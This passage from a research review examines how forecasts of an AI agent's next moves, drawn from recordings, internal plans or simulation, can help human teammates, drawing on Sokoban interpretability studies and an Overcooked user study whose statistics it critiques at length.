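Much of the recent work on prediction in Overcooked is instead about predicting the human's actions to help the agent. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an agent that predicts what its partner will do before choosing its own action. If a soup is ready and the human is likely to deliver it, the agent starts fetching onions for the next one. In games with people, this agent had the highest average score in all five kitchens, and a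 version without the prediction had the lowest, although not every difference was significant. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* describes an agent that predicts the next state of the whole game. Comparing the partner's predicted position with its current one shows which way the agent expects the partner to move.

These results suggest that knowing a partner's next move helps in this game, at least for an agent that can use the information instantly. A person has to notice the forecast, interpret it and act on it within a fraction of a second.

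## Predicting actions from the agent's internals or from simulation

Wang and colleagues treated their Overcooked agents as black boxes, so their predictor learned only from recordings. A developer who trained the agent can usually also read the numbers inside the network while it computes a move, or copy the agent into a simulator and run it for a few steps. Chung and colleagues measured how much each kind of access improves a forecast. They compare the first to recording an animal's neural activity, and the second to putting the animal in an artificial copy of its surroundings and watching what it does.

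### Four agents playing Sokoban

Their test game was Sokoban, a single-player puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

Chung and colleagues trained four kinds of agent for 25 million steps each. MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly by searching in a learned world model, a network that predicts what follows from an action. DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) has no world model, but it runs its network several times before each move and carries a memory from one move to the next. Chung and colleagues class it as an implicit planner because it solves more levels when it gets extra computing time. They class the fourth agent, IMPALA, named after its training algorithm, as non-planning because it has no world model and shows no planning-like behaviour.

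Each agent had its own predictor, which learned to forecast the agent's next five actions from up to 50,000 recorded examples. The basic version received the current state and the action the agent was taking. A second version also received the agent's "inner state", something the agent had computed while choosing that action. A forecast counted as right only if all five actions were right.

| Agent | Type | Inner state given to the predictor | Effect on accuracy |
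|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Explicit planning | The sequence of moves its search visited most | Rose from 40% to 87% |
| Thinker | Explicit planning | All the sequences it tried out | Large rise |
| DRC | Implicit planning | Hidden activations | Moderate rise |
| IMPALA | Non-planning | Activations of its last convolutional layer | Small to moderate rise |

The entry for IMPALA is vague because Chung and colleagues call the gains for DRC and IMPALA moderate in the paper but call IMPALA's gain minimal in the accompanying slides.

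MuZero's figures need converting before one can compare them with the Overcooked accuracies, which count single actions. If errors at different steps are independent, the per-step accuracy is the fifth root of the whole-sequence accuracy:

0.40^(1/5) ≈ 83%

0.87^(1/5) ≈ 97%

Seeing the plan therefore cut errors from about one action in 6 to about one in 36. Errors probably cluster, in which case per-step accuracy was somewhat lower both with and without the plan. Even so, MuZero without its plan was about as predictable as the FCP agent in Overcooked, which averaged 80% with people. This loose comparison between two different games suggests that seeing a plan improves predictions a lot even when forecasts from behaviour alone are already decent.

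Even with the plan, 13% of the forecasts were wrong. MuZero searches again after every move, so presumably it sometimes finds a better sequence and drops the old one.

The predictors also had to forecast whether the agent would step on a certain blue tile within five steps. The tile had no effect on the reward. MuZero's and Thinker's plans helped with this too, since a list of moves shows where the agent will go. The activations of DRC and IMPALA did not help, probably because those agents did not need to represent the tile. A teammate could have the same difficulty predicting whether the agent will walk past a particular counter, because the agent's network may contain nothing about that counter.

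### Letting a copy of the agent play on

The simulation method needs no plan and no understanding of the network. It works as follows:

1. The world model takes the current state and the agent's current action, and predicts the next state.
2. The policy receives this predicted state and outputs an action, as it would in the real game.
3. The world model predicts what follows from that action, and the two take turns until the policy has produced five actions.

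The CoRI paper suggests this for reactive policies. Chung and colleagues gave the resulting sequence to their predictor as extra input for DRC and IMPALA. One run was enough because the policy and the world model were both deterministic. If the policy picked moves at random, one would run the simulation many times and count how often each sequence occurred.

When the world model was accurate, simulating the agent in it worked better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, both for actions and for the blue tile. That makes sense, because a copy of the agent in a near-perfect copy of the game does nearly what the original does. An agent with no known plan can therefore be easier to predict than one that plans, if somebody can run it in an accurate simulation.

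Chung and colleagues then made the world model worse in three ways:

| Setting | Change | What the world model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 32 channels in part of the network instead of 128 | It let a box pass through a wall and left out the blue tile |
| Random dynamics | The game replaced 25% of the agent's actions with doing nothing | The agent gradually faded from the predicted picture |
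| Noisy position | The game displayed the agent up to one step from where it was | The agent vanished from the predicted picture |

Action accuracy generally fell more for the simulation method than for the method that used internal plans. The paper and its appendix show these falls only in graphs without printed values, so their direction is safer to quote than their size.

A search can still find a sensible plan with a poor world model, because it mainly needs to rank moves by value. The simulation method instead feeds the policy whatever the world model produces. If that is a picture with no agent in it, the policy faces a situation that never came up in training, and its next move there is a poor guide to its next move in the real game. Chung and colleagues add in their slides that MuZero and Thinker could adapt to the flaws in their models, while DRC and IMPALA were not trained with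 a flawed model.

When the dynamics are random, part of the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about either method. The chance that the game cancels none of five consecutive actions is 0.75⁵ ≈ 24%. After a cancelled move, the agent often tries the same move again, so the real sequence becomes "up, up, up, left" when the forecast was "up, up, left". Whole-sequence accuracy counts this as a failure, even though a slight delay would matter little to a teammate.

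A bigger problem with the comparison is that the method and the agent changed together. Chung and colleagues used internal plans for MuZero and Thinker and simulation for DRC and IMPALA. They also trained only one agent of each type for each of the three settings. The explanation about unfamiliar states is convincing, but the experiment does not show that simulation would be more fragile than internal plans on the same agent. For the blue tile, neither method was consistently more robust.

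### Decoding routes from a policy without a planner

Later work on DRC agents found much more in the network than the traces of a plan that the moderate gain could suggest. DRC suits this kind of research because each of its three layers keeps a separate set of 32 memory values for every square of the board. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, read these values with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers.

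One probe predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto a square, and another in which direction it would next push a box off it. Both could answer "up", "down", "left", "right" or "never". If **g** is the list of 32 values for a square, and **w**_k is a list of 32 weights for answer *k*, the probe picks the answer with the highest score:

score(*k*) = **w**_k · **g**

A probe of this kind has only 5 × 32 = 160 weights, so it can hardly work out a Sokoban solution by itself. Bush and colleagues also trained similar probes on the picture of the board instead of the agent's memory, and these did far worse. The agent's own computation must therefore have supplied most of the information.

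The answers, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly form connected routes along which the agent will walk or push a box to a target, though some have gaps. When the researchers held the agent still for five steps, giving it more time to compute before moving, the arrows matched its later behaviour more closely.

A network can contain information about its future moves without using it to choose them. Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent used this information by editing its memory during play. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" to the squares on the short route and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. The edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

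The edits redirected the agent's own walk in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer, and redirected a box in 56% to 81%. Edits of similar size using random weights succeeded in 28% to 34% of attempts for the walk and 4% to 32% for a box. So the arrows influence what the agent does, at least in 400 levels designed for this test.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their box probe correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead, far beyond the three steps the Overcooked predictor attempted. Editing a box's direction had the intended effect in 49% of cases, or in 82.5% if success with any of the three alternative directions counted. For the agent's own direction, the figures were only 7% and 21%.

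The routes of the boxes show what the agent is working towards, but a teammate also needs to know where they might bump into the agent. That depends on the agent's own steps, which were harder to decode and to change.

### Reading the plan directly

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that the probes were unnecessary. The DRC has 96 channels, each holding one number per square, and 59 of them directly represent routes. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. The earlier probes had also put weight on channels that only correlated with the plan.

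When the researchers erased what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference. Editing the channels for box and agent movement made the agent take a different move, chosen by the researchers, in 88% of cases. Editing only the channels for the agent's own movement worked in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for the probe. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to these channels affecting the next move only when the agent is not pushing a box, since the test also included moments when it was.

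The paper also traces how the network forms these routes. The network marks a first step next to each box and each target, then repeatedly extends the routes by a square or so, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. If a route hits an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it. If two routes are equally good, both are visible at first, until the slightly stronger one suppresses the other. The weights that extend a route encode where each move leads, so the agent has learned part of a world model without being given one. The main analysis covers one network, but the researchers found the same mechanisms in four other separately trained networks.

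Forming a plan takes time, so a display of the plan would be least reliable at the start of a level. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that DRC sometimes walks in a circle before it touches a box, usually within the first five steps. At the start of these circles, the decoded plan matched the agent's later behaviour less well than at comparable moments in other games. The F1 score, which penalises both missed moves and false alarms, was 51% instead of 68%. The plan then improved faster during the circle than at other times. Making the agent wait six steps before moving removed about three-quarters of the early circles. A human partner would probably mistake the circling for a malfunction, but the agent is using the time to work out a route.

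Oddly, Chung and colleagues got only a moderate improvement from the same kind of activations. One possible reason is that their DRC trained for 25 million steps, while the one Bush and colleagues examined trained for 250 million. The 2024 study found that most of the benefit of extra thinking time appeared over the first 70 million steps, so Chung and colleagues' agent may have had a less developed plan. The task was also harder in one respect, because the arrows show which way the agent or a box will go at each square, but not when, and the predictor had to put them in order and get all five moves right.

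### Whether an opaque policy has a plan after all

These results show that DRC does have a plan to communicate in Sokoban, even though it was trained without a planner. The agent stores future moves and uses them to choose its actions. A program could read out these moves and draw them on the board, much as it could draw MuZero's plan.

It is less clear that the same holds for a self-play agent in Overcooked. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in Mini PacMan, and in Sokoban with a ResNet, a common type of image network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment. Sokoban strongly favours planning, because a single short-sighted push can make a level unsolvable. In Overcooked, a cook can pick up a misplaced onion, so training puts less pressure on the agent to look far ahead. A partner's unpredictable moves would also make a long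 plan less useful. DRC's plan is also unusually easy to find, because its memory matches the Sokoban board square by square.

A developer could check whether an agent has a plan by training probes on its activations. Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 recorded games, which is not many for a simulated environment, and the same method should work on any agent whose network is open. If the probes did no better on the agent's activations than on the picture of the kitchen, that would be some evidence that the agent had no plan to show, though a more complicated probe might still find one.

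An agent may change its plan after someone has found it. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a bad plan on DRC in the 2024 study, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. This is good for solving puzzles, but a teammate who had seen the first plan would need to know about the change.

### Simulating a game with a human in it

Sokoban has one player, so the simulator only has to model the game accurately. In a shared kitchen, a rollout (a simulated continuation of the game) also requires guessing the human's action at each step.

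Otherwise, Overcooked is well suited to this method. The game can serve as the world model because its rules are known and deterministic, so the main thing missing is a prediction of what the human will do. The agent's first action can be forecast without guessing the human's, so forecasting three actions takes two guesses about the human, and forecasting five takes four.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that a model of the human guesses each action correctly 70% of the time, and a wrong guess changes the agent's next move in one case out of five. The simulation then goes wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 per human action, and the chance that the whole forecast is right is

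0.94² ≈ 88% for three actions

0.94⁴ ≈ 78% for five

In a cramped kitchen, where the players constantly get in each other's way, perhaps half of the wrong guesses would matter. The chances then fall to 0.85² ≈ 72% and 0.85⁴ ≈ 52%. These errors arise even though the simulator and the policy are both exact.

The easiest model of the human is a second copy of the agent, but it is a bad one for a self-play agent because the copy would know all the agent's private habits and a human wouldn't. A network trained to imitate human players would be better. The agent in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* comes close to having a partner model built in, since it must anticipate its partner to predict the next state well. It predicted human players' movements better than chance, which is a low bar. The predictions were less accurate in games with lower scores,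 so they may work worst for the players who most need help. The agent's memory also reflected its partner's general skill more than what the partner was about to do.

A simulator can also show how the robot would respond to different choices by the human, which a single forecast cannot. In the narrow passage, it can run the robot once with the human taking the upper route and once with the human taking the lower one. If the robot takes the other route in both runs, the human can take either. If it takes the upper route in both, the human should take the lower one. This information is closer to what the human needs for an agreement than a list of the robot's next few moves.

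Seeing a forecast may change what the human does, and the model of the human then has to account for that change. The Sokoban experiments did not face this problem because nobody played alongside the agent or saw its predicted moves. The study with the built-in partner model had human players, but it does not report showing them any predictions.

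## Whether showing predicted actions improves team performance

Wang and colleagues showed people predictions during play and measured whether their teams scored more. They recruited 87 people aged 18 to 55, mostly online, and divided them into three groups, keeping each person in one group throughout. One group saw no predictions, another saw random ones, and the third saw those of the trained predictor. After passing a tutorial, each person played ten 80-second games, one with the SP agent and one with the FCP agent in each of five kitchens. They discarded about 1% of the games as clearly broken, which left 860.

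For each of the three predicted actions, the game drew an arrow or icon on the kitchen floor where the agent would probably be at that point. The marks varied gradually in size and transparency, so a player could tell their order. In one screenshot, the agent is carrying an ingredient and the arrows point right, right and up. A player could infer that the agent is about to fill a pot.

### Higher scores in four of the five kitchens

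Teams earned the usual points for each soup, plus partial credit for soups still in progress at the end. Wang and colleagues first compared the three groups across all kitchens with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks every game by score and checks whether one group's games tend to rank higher than another's. The groups differed significantly with both the SP agent (H = 10.83, p = 0.004) and the FCP agent (H = 15.23, p < 0.001). They then compared the trained predictor with no prediction in each kitchen. Teams with the predictor scored significantly higher in four kitchens, even after correction for multiple comparisons. In the fifth, Clear Division, the two groups did not differ significantly.

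The forecasts helped even with the FCP agent, which already scored significantly higher than the SP agent. This fits the earlier point that training the agent better and giving the human better information are separate remedies.

The paper shows its average scores only as bars in a chart and gives no effect sizes, but the test statistics allow a rough estimate. For a Kruskal-Wallis test on *n* games, H / (*n* − 1) is the share of the variation in ranks that goes with the group:

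SP: 10.83 / 429 ≈ 2.5%

FCP: 15.23 / 429 ≈ 3.6%

These shares are small partly because the tests mixed all five kitchens, and some kitchens probably yield more soup than others whatever is on the screen. Comparisons within one kitchen avoid this. With about 29 people in each group, a t-test reaches p = 0.05 only if the two averages differ by roughly

2.0 × √(2/29) ≈ 0.53 standard deviations

The paper's wording suggests that Wang and colleagues ran a separate test for each agent in each kitchen. If so, all eight differences across the four kitchens were at least this large, which would be a moderate benefit. The true benefit is probably somewhat smaller, because small experiments tend to reach significance when chance has enlarged the difference.

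### When the agent has two good routes

Wang and colleagues reviewed recordings of the games and concluded that forecasts help most when there are several reasonable plans. They give two examples in which an agent on its way to serve soup could take either of two routes. In one, described earlier, the agent left its shortest route because the human was in the way. In the other, the FCP agent took the upper route, while the SP agent took the lower one even though the human was in its way. A player used to the FCP agent going around them might expect the same from the SP agent, and the arrows could correct that expectation before they collided. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate how a forecast can help, and the forecasts were perfectly right in both, so the cases don't show how often forecasts helped.

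Players had much less to work out in Clear Division. One cook fills the pots at the top and the other serves the soup, an obvious division of labour that kept most teams' routes apart. The FCP agent also had no notable advantage over the SP agent there, which supports the view that this kitchen needs little coordination. Bad forecasts probably don't explain why showing predictions didn't help, since the predictor got about 80% of the agents' actions right. The players' own guesses (*g* in the earlier calculation) were probably about as good as the forecasts (*q*).

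However, everyone also played Clear Division last. By then each person had played eight games, four with each agent, so the players without forecasts may have caught up. Because the order of kitchens was fixed, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the kitchen from the effect of practice.

With a capable agent, people can also play better or worse without much change in the team's score. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports a human-AI study in Overcooked in which the agent could do most of the work alone. People delivered a growing share of the dishes over time, but the team's score did not noticeably change. If the agents in Clear Division were similarly self-sufficient, a human who coordinated better might have added little to the score.

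The null result is also imprecise. With 29 people per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about half a standard deviation on either side of the measured difference, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

### How players rated the forecasts

After each game, players answered four questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Wang and colleagues analysed the answers only for the four kitchens where scores had improved, because they wanted to know what caused the improvement.

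| Question | Trained predictor compared with no prediction | Trained predictor compared with random prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the agent | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Satisfaction with the predictor | Not applicable | Higher (SP p = 0.021, FCP p < 0.001) |
| Ability to predict the agent's intention | Higher (p < 0.05) | Higher (p < 0.05) |
| Efficiency of cooperation | No significant difference | Higher (SP p = 0.016, FCP p < 0.001) |

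Teams with the trained predictor scored more than teams without predictions. The people in them felt better able to predict the agent, but they did not rate the cooperation as significantly more efficient. By contrast, Le Guillou and colleagues found that displaying their planning agent's intentions raised trust but not scores.

Wang and colleagues suggest that their players tended to choose middling ratings because each had seen only one kind of display. Players who saw random predictions, without being told they were random, typically gave the useless predictor a 3 or 4. This tendency toward middling ratings may well have hidden some real differences between the groups.

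Players' ratings of how well they could predict the agent are weak evidence about situation awareness, because someone with arrows on the screen may feel that they know what comes next without being able to use that information. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends having people predict the agent's next action, or its goal for the next few actions, and checking whether they are right. Players could read the next action off the arrows, so asking about the goal would be the fairer test. The game could pause, hide the arrows and ask the player whether the agent was going for a dish or an onion.

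### What the random predictions rule out

The random group saw the same kind of display, but its predictions were worthless. If the trained predictor had raised scores only because the screen looked more sophisticated, or because players who believed they had help tried harder, random predictions should have raised scores too. Wang and colleagues conclude that the improvement was not a placebo effect.

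They are probably right, but they do not report the most direct test, which would compare scores between the trained predictor and the random one. Wang and colleagues state in the shorter conference version that the pairwise comparisons of scores were between the trained predictor and no prediction. The Kruskal-Wallis tests show that at least one of the three groups differed from another, but not that the trained predictor beat the random one.

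Random predictions are also easy to recognize. If the display picked each action with equal probability, a single arrow would be right one time in six and the whole forecast one time in 216. Many arrows would point into walls and counters. Players may have stopped looking at them during the first game, which would make the display a poor placebo. If players kept looking, the random arrows might have distracted them and lowered their scores. The comparison with no prediction is therefore more useful for judging how much the forecasts helped.

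A harder test would use plausible forecasts that do not depend on this particular agent's habits. The display could assume that the agent will repeat its last move or take the shortest path to the nearest useful object, or it could show the SP agent's predicted actions while the FCP agent is playing. If these forecasts raised scores as much as the trained predictor did, the benefit would come from a general hint about where a cook is likely to walk, or just from a reminder to watch one's partner. There would then be no need to train a separate predictor for each agent.

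### Counting people instead of games

The overall tests treat the 430 games with each agent as independent, but the games came from 87 people who played about five each. A keen gamer will probably score well in most of their five games, so the fifth adds less information than a game by somebody new. If each person plays *m* games, and two games by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then *n* games carry about as much information as

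*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Wang and colleagues do not report the correlation. If it is 0.3, the 430 games are worth

430 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 430 / 2.2 ≈ 195

Dividing each H by 2.2 gives a rough idea of what this does to the results:

| Agent | Reported H | Reported p | Corrected H | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | 10.83 | 0.004 | 4.9 | 0.085 |
| FCP | 15.23 | < 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.03 |

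On this assumption, the difference for the SP agent is no longer significant. It stays significant only if the correlation is below about 0.2, while the result for the FCP agent stays significant up to about 0.39.

This correction may be too large, though. Everyone played in all five kitchens, so easy and hard kitchens were almost evenly balanced across the groups, but the tests still included the differences between kitchens as noise. If kitchens account for half the variation in scores, and the correlation of 0.3 applies to the rest, the right divisor is about 1.1 instead of 2.2, and the p-value for the SP agent is about 0.007, close to the reported one. The overall result could therefore be about as strong as it looks or much weaker, depending on how much kitchens and people differ.

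The ratings have the same problem. The tests on them have 224 and 226 degrees of freedom, which means Wang and colleagues counted each player's four ratings separately. Counting each player once, in two groups of 29, would have given 56. If a player's ratings had a correlation of 0.3 with one another, the trained predictor's advantages over the random one in satisfaction and efficiency would both have p-values just under 0.1 with the SP agent. The advantages with the FCP agent would remain significant.

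The tests within single kitchens are more reliable because, if they were run separately for each agent, each person contributed only one game to each test. But the same people took part in all of them, so successes in four kitchens are not four independent confirmations. If the group with the trained predictor happened to contain better gamers, it would tend to do better in every kitchen. The paper does not say whether people were assigned to groups at random, and it reports no scores from before the forecasts appeared, so readers cannot check whether the groups started out equal.

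Still, chance differences in skill between the groups are unlikely to explain the whole result. With random assignment, two groups of 29 and a correlation of 0.3, they would shift the comparison by less than 0.3 standard deviations 95% of the time. That could exaggerate the benefit, but it would rarely produce a difference of half a standard deviation repeatedly across the kitchens.

A mixed-effects analysis would deal with most of these problems, and the existing 860 games would be enough for it. It estimates the effects of the display, the kitchen and the agent together, with a separate adjustment for each player's general skill:

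score = display + kitchen + agent + (display × kitchen) + (display × agent) + player + error

The display terms would give the benefit in points, with a confidence interval. The two products would show whether the benefit varied between kitchens or between agents. It is unclear whether the benefit in Clear Division differed from that in the other four kitchens, because similar benefits can be significant in one kitchen and non-significant in another. Even this analysis could not separate the effect of the Clear Division kitchen from the effect of its place at the end.

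Other studies of teamwork do keep track of who played which game. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) compared three agents, each of which played one four-minute round with every participant. A mixed analysis of variance, which compared each person's rounds with one another, found a significant difference in team scores (F(2, 166) = 5.76, p = 0.003). The 166 error degrees of freedom imply data from 86 people, although they had played about three times as many rounds. Wang and colleagues had good reason not to give every player all three displays, because someone who had learned an agent's routes from the arrows would still know them after the arrows disappeared. But they could still have accounted for repeated games by the same person.

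### Comparisons that the experiment lacks

The experiment compared the forecast arrows only with random arrows and with no arrows. Even if the forecasts helped as much as the reported results suggest, something simpler might have helped more.

A group that saw the agent's true next actions would be a useful addition. The agent could choose its moves three steps in advance, though it would then react more slowly to the human. If perfect forecasts raised scores no further, a better predictor would be of little use. Wang and colleagues write that the improvement depends heavily on accuracy, but their evidence is mainly the contrast between the trained predictor and a random one. They could also check whether players scored more in games where the forecasts were more accurate, although such a link may arise partly because good players make the agent easier to predict.

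The study could have included another group that saw the agent's goal, such as "getting a dish", instead of its moves. Fernandes and Sardinha found no significant benefit from announcing the agent's subtasks, but they used a different agent and kitchen, and their game ran twice as fast, so we can't tell from the two studies which kind of information is better. Finding out would require testing the same agents with both displays.

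Another option is to explain the agent's behaviour instead of showing its predicted actions. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people watched part of an agent's behaviour and predicted its next action, then read an explanation and predicted again. Explanations from the paper's main method multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by between 4 and 18, depending on whether they were compared with no explanation or with one of two simpler kinds. Multiplying the odds by 4 would take someone from 50% correct to 80%. People predicted about as well with these explanations as with ones written by human experts. These results are much better than those of the older studies of saliency maps, but the participants were observers with time to read. A future study could test whether someone who had read such an explanation before the game would still need the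 arrows during it.

Practice may be the most important thing missing from Wang and colleagues' experiment. Each player met each agent only once in each kitchen, so the experiment measured how forecasts help people with a partner they barely know. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) compared reading documentation about the agent, training alongside it, and no preparation in a simulated surveillance mission with 60 people. Both forms of preparation helped people develop sophisticated team strategies sooner. Documentation worked fastest, but it also made people so cautious that they missed high scores. If people could learn the SP agent's usual routes in a few extra rounds, the forecasts might be useful mainly in the first ten minutes.

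### Experiments since 2024

The study seems to have no published replication, and the most similar later experiments differ from it in important ways. The largest, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir's *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (2025), tested whether people benefit from seeing what an agent believes about them. In the task, a person walks to one of several stations while the agent works out which one and fetches the right tool. Some participants could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, others could see this by clicking a button, and the rest could not see it.

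Teams needed almost the same number of steps in all three conditions (F = 0.036, p = 0.965) and took almost the same time (p = 0.928). If the 279 people in the analysis were evenly divided, a comparison between two conditions would detect a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations roughly four times in five, so a large benefit is unlikely.

This result does not directly contradict Wang and colleagues' finding. The agent followed a simple hand-written rule, ruling out stations the person moved away from, and about 65% of participants noticed that its movements depended on which way they walked. They also played each scenario three times. People could therefore learn a good deal about the agent by watching it, which would be harder with a self-play agent they met once per kitchen. But Amitai and colleagues note that their result fits earlier work, including a human-robot study by Pérez-D'Arpino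 and colleagues in which sharing intentions raised trust but did not significantly improve performance. Wang and colleagues' positive result is somewhat unusual in this literature.

Two other recent studies do show people what a learned agent will do next, but the person supervises the agent and takes over when it is about to make a mistake. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, draw a simulated car's or robot arm's predicted path on screen. The forecast is crude because it assumes the agent will repeat its current action. Cai and colleagues write that the display significantly reduces the supervisor's mental burden. Their agent also learned faster than one trained with an earlier method, but the training method changed along with the display, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of seeing the path.

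*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the two. Each time one of its robot policies runs, it produces the next 30 actions, or 1.5 seconds of movement. The robot carries out the first ten, then runs the policy again and discards the other 20. So these policies have a plan to show, though it is very short and most of it is never carried out. A headset draws the planned path of the gripper in the real workspace, and the operator takes control if the path looks wrong. The operator's corrections then become training data for the policy.

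The researchers also collected corrections without the headset, when the operator could only watch the robot, and retrained the policy on each set in two ways. Imitation training teaches the policy to copy the operator's corrections. Preference training also teaches it to avoid the movement the operator rejected. The table shows the share of 25 test runs in which the retrained robot, working alone, completed the task.

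| Task | Imitation, without preview | Imitation, with preview | Preference, without preview | Preference, with preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 56% | 56% | 48% | 56% |
| Fold a towel | 48% | 40% | 36% | 68% |
| Cook a carrot | 24% | 28% | 24% | 52% |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 16% | 40% |

Corrections made with the preview raised average success from 31% to 54% under preference training, but only from 37% to 40% under imitation training. Each set of corrections came from just five episodes, so a few well or badly chosen interventions could have strongly affected the results. Preference training on a mixture of the two sets gave success rates between 0% and 20%, worse than either set alone, which also suggests the results depend on more than the preview.

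None of these figures measures how well a person and a robot work together. But Jiang and colleagues also counted how often the retrained robots made recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong, which robots can learn to do from corrections that began after a mistake. After imitation training on corrections made without the preview, robots made 214 of these unneeded movements in 120 successful episodes, compared with 21 after training on corrections made with it. Operators who had the preview apparently stepped in earlier, so a second and a half of warning seems to be enough for people to act on, at least when their only job is to watch the robot.

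## What to display, how far ahead, and what happens when it is wrong

The Overcooked players who saw predicted actions had 0.6 seconds of warning, less than half as much as the robot operators, and they had to make soup at the same time. An equally accurate forecast may help the players much less, so the design of the display matters as well as the quality of the predictor.

### What a player can do in 0.6 seconds

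The forecast by Wang and colleagues covers three moves of 0.2 seconds each, or 0.6 seconds in total. A player has less time than that to react, because the agent is already making the first move when the forecast appears. The third move begins 0.4 seconds later, so a player who wants to stay out of the agent's way has to press a key by then.

People usually need about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and longer if they have to choose between several buttons. Looking at a display also takes time. Just before the first set of questions in the robot dog experiment by Qu and colleagues, participants' gaze rested on one spot for an average of 0.25 seconds with the headset and 0.31 seconds with the phone. They were walking around a room, so the figures are only a rough guide, but a single look at the arrows would take more than half of the 0.4 seconds.

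The arrows are more useful than this suggests because the game redraws them at every step. While the agent walks straight down a corridor, the player has plenty of time to read them. They help most when the agent is about to turn, since they can show the turn up to 0.4 seconds early. That may be just enough time to stop before entering a doorway. But Wang and colleagues had slowed the game to give players more time. At ten steps per second, the speed that both Le Guillou and colleagues and Fernandes and Sardinha used, the third move would begin 0.2 seconds after the forecast appeared, which is too soon for almost anyone to react.

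The predictions, shown as arrows, probably help mainly by preventing collisions. The agent can walk at most three cells in 0.6 seconds, while a soup takes four seconds to cook, so the arrows rarely extend from one job to the next. Wang and colleagues conclude that the predictions also help with strategy, because scores rose in kitchens with different demands. In Double Rings, for example, players have to divide the work as well as choose paths. But a higher score there could come from better paths alone, and both of their illustrated examples are about paths.

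Researchers could test this with the existing recordings by counting how often the players blocked each other and how often both fetched a dish for the same soup. If the arrows mainly prevent collisions, players who saw them should have blocked each other less but duplicated work about as often as everyone else.

### Why a longer forecast is more useful and less accurate

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a player needs half a second to notice a forecast and respond, and each predicted move has a 95% chance of being right if all the earlier ones were.

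| Moves forecast | Time covered | Time left after reacting | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 s | 0.1 s | 86% |
| 5 | 1.0 s | 0.5 s | 77% |
| 10 | 2.0 s | 1.5 s | 60% |
| 20 | 4.0 s | 3.5 s | 36% |

Showing ten moves ahead instead of three gives the player 15 times as long to act, but raises the chance of an error from 14% to 40%. In practice, accuracy might fall faster, because the player makes another choice at every step and the agent may respond to it.

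The agent's destination can be easier to predict than its route, though, so a forecast several seconds ahead is more likely to be right if it shows the destination but not the route.

### Arrows, destinations and subtasks

| Display | What the human still has to work out | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Arrows for the next moves | Where the agent is going and what it will do there | A collision or an unnecessary step aside, usually less than a second |
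| A marked destination | Which way the agent will go, and what it will do on arrival | A wasted trip, perhaps several seconds |
| A named subtask, such as "get a dish" | Which dish, and which way the agent will go | A wasted trip or a job that nobody does, and possibly a feeling that the agent broke a promise |

The best display depends on the problem. In the narrow passage from the introduction, the human already knows that the robot wants to reach the other side, so marking its destination would add nothing, but arrows showing its next few steps would remove the uncertainty. When two cooks might both fetch a dish, marking the destination is more useful than arrows, because the first few steps towards the dishes may look the same as those towards the onions.

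The robot dog experiment may have had a mismatch between what the display showed and what people had to predict. Two of the three questions about the robot's future were about which part of the room it would go to next. The arrows showed the next 4.5 metres of its path in a room about 9 metres long, so they may have ended before the robot's destination. Qu and colleagues found that people who saw the arrows on the floor answered such questions no better than people who saw them on a phone. Marking the destination might have helped both groups.

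If there is time for only one message, it should rule out as many wrong guesses as possible. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, describe a way of choosing it. Their agent has a plan and an estimate of what the listener believes, and it picks the statement that most increases the probability the listener gives to the true plan:

*P*(plan | statement) ∝ *P*(statement | plan) · *P*(plan)

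Suppose a listener thinks a robot is equally likely to be following any of four plans. Three involve fetching a dish, but only one involves serving soup. Hearing "I'll fetch a dish" raises the probability of the right plan from 1/4 to 1/3, while hearing "I'll serve soup" raises it to 1. In a user study, people guessed the robot's goal much sooner when it chose the statements that most raised this probability than when it described its plan in forward or reverse order. On average, the most informative actions were those that directly achieved part of the goal. This supports showing the end of a trip before its steps, though participants only had to guess the robot's goal, not avoid the robot.

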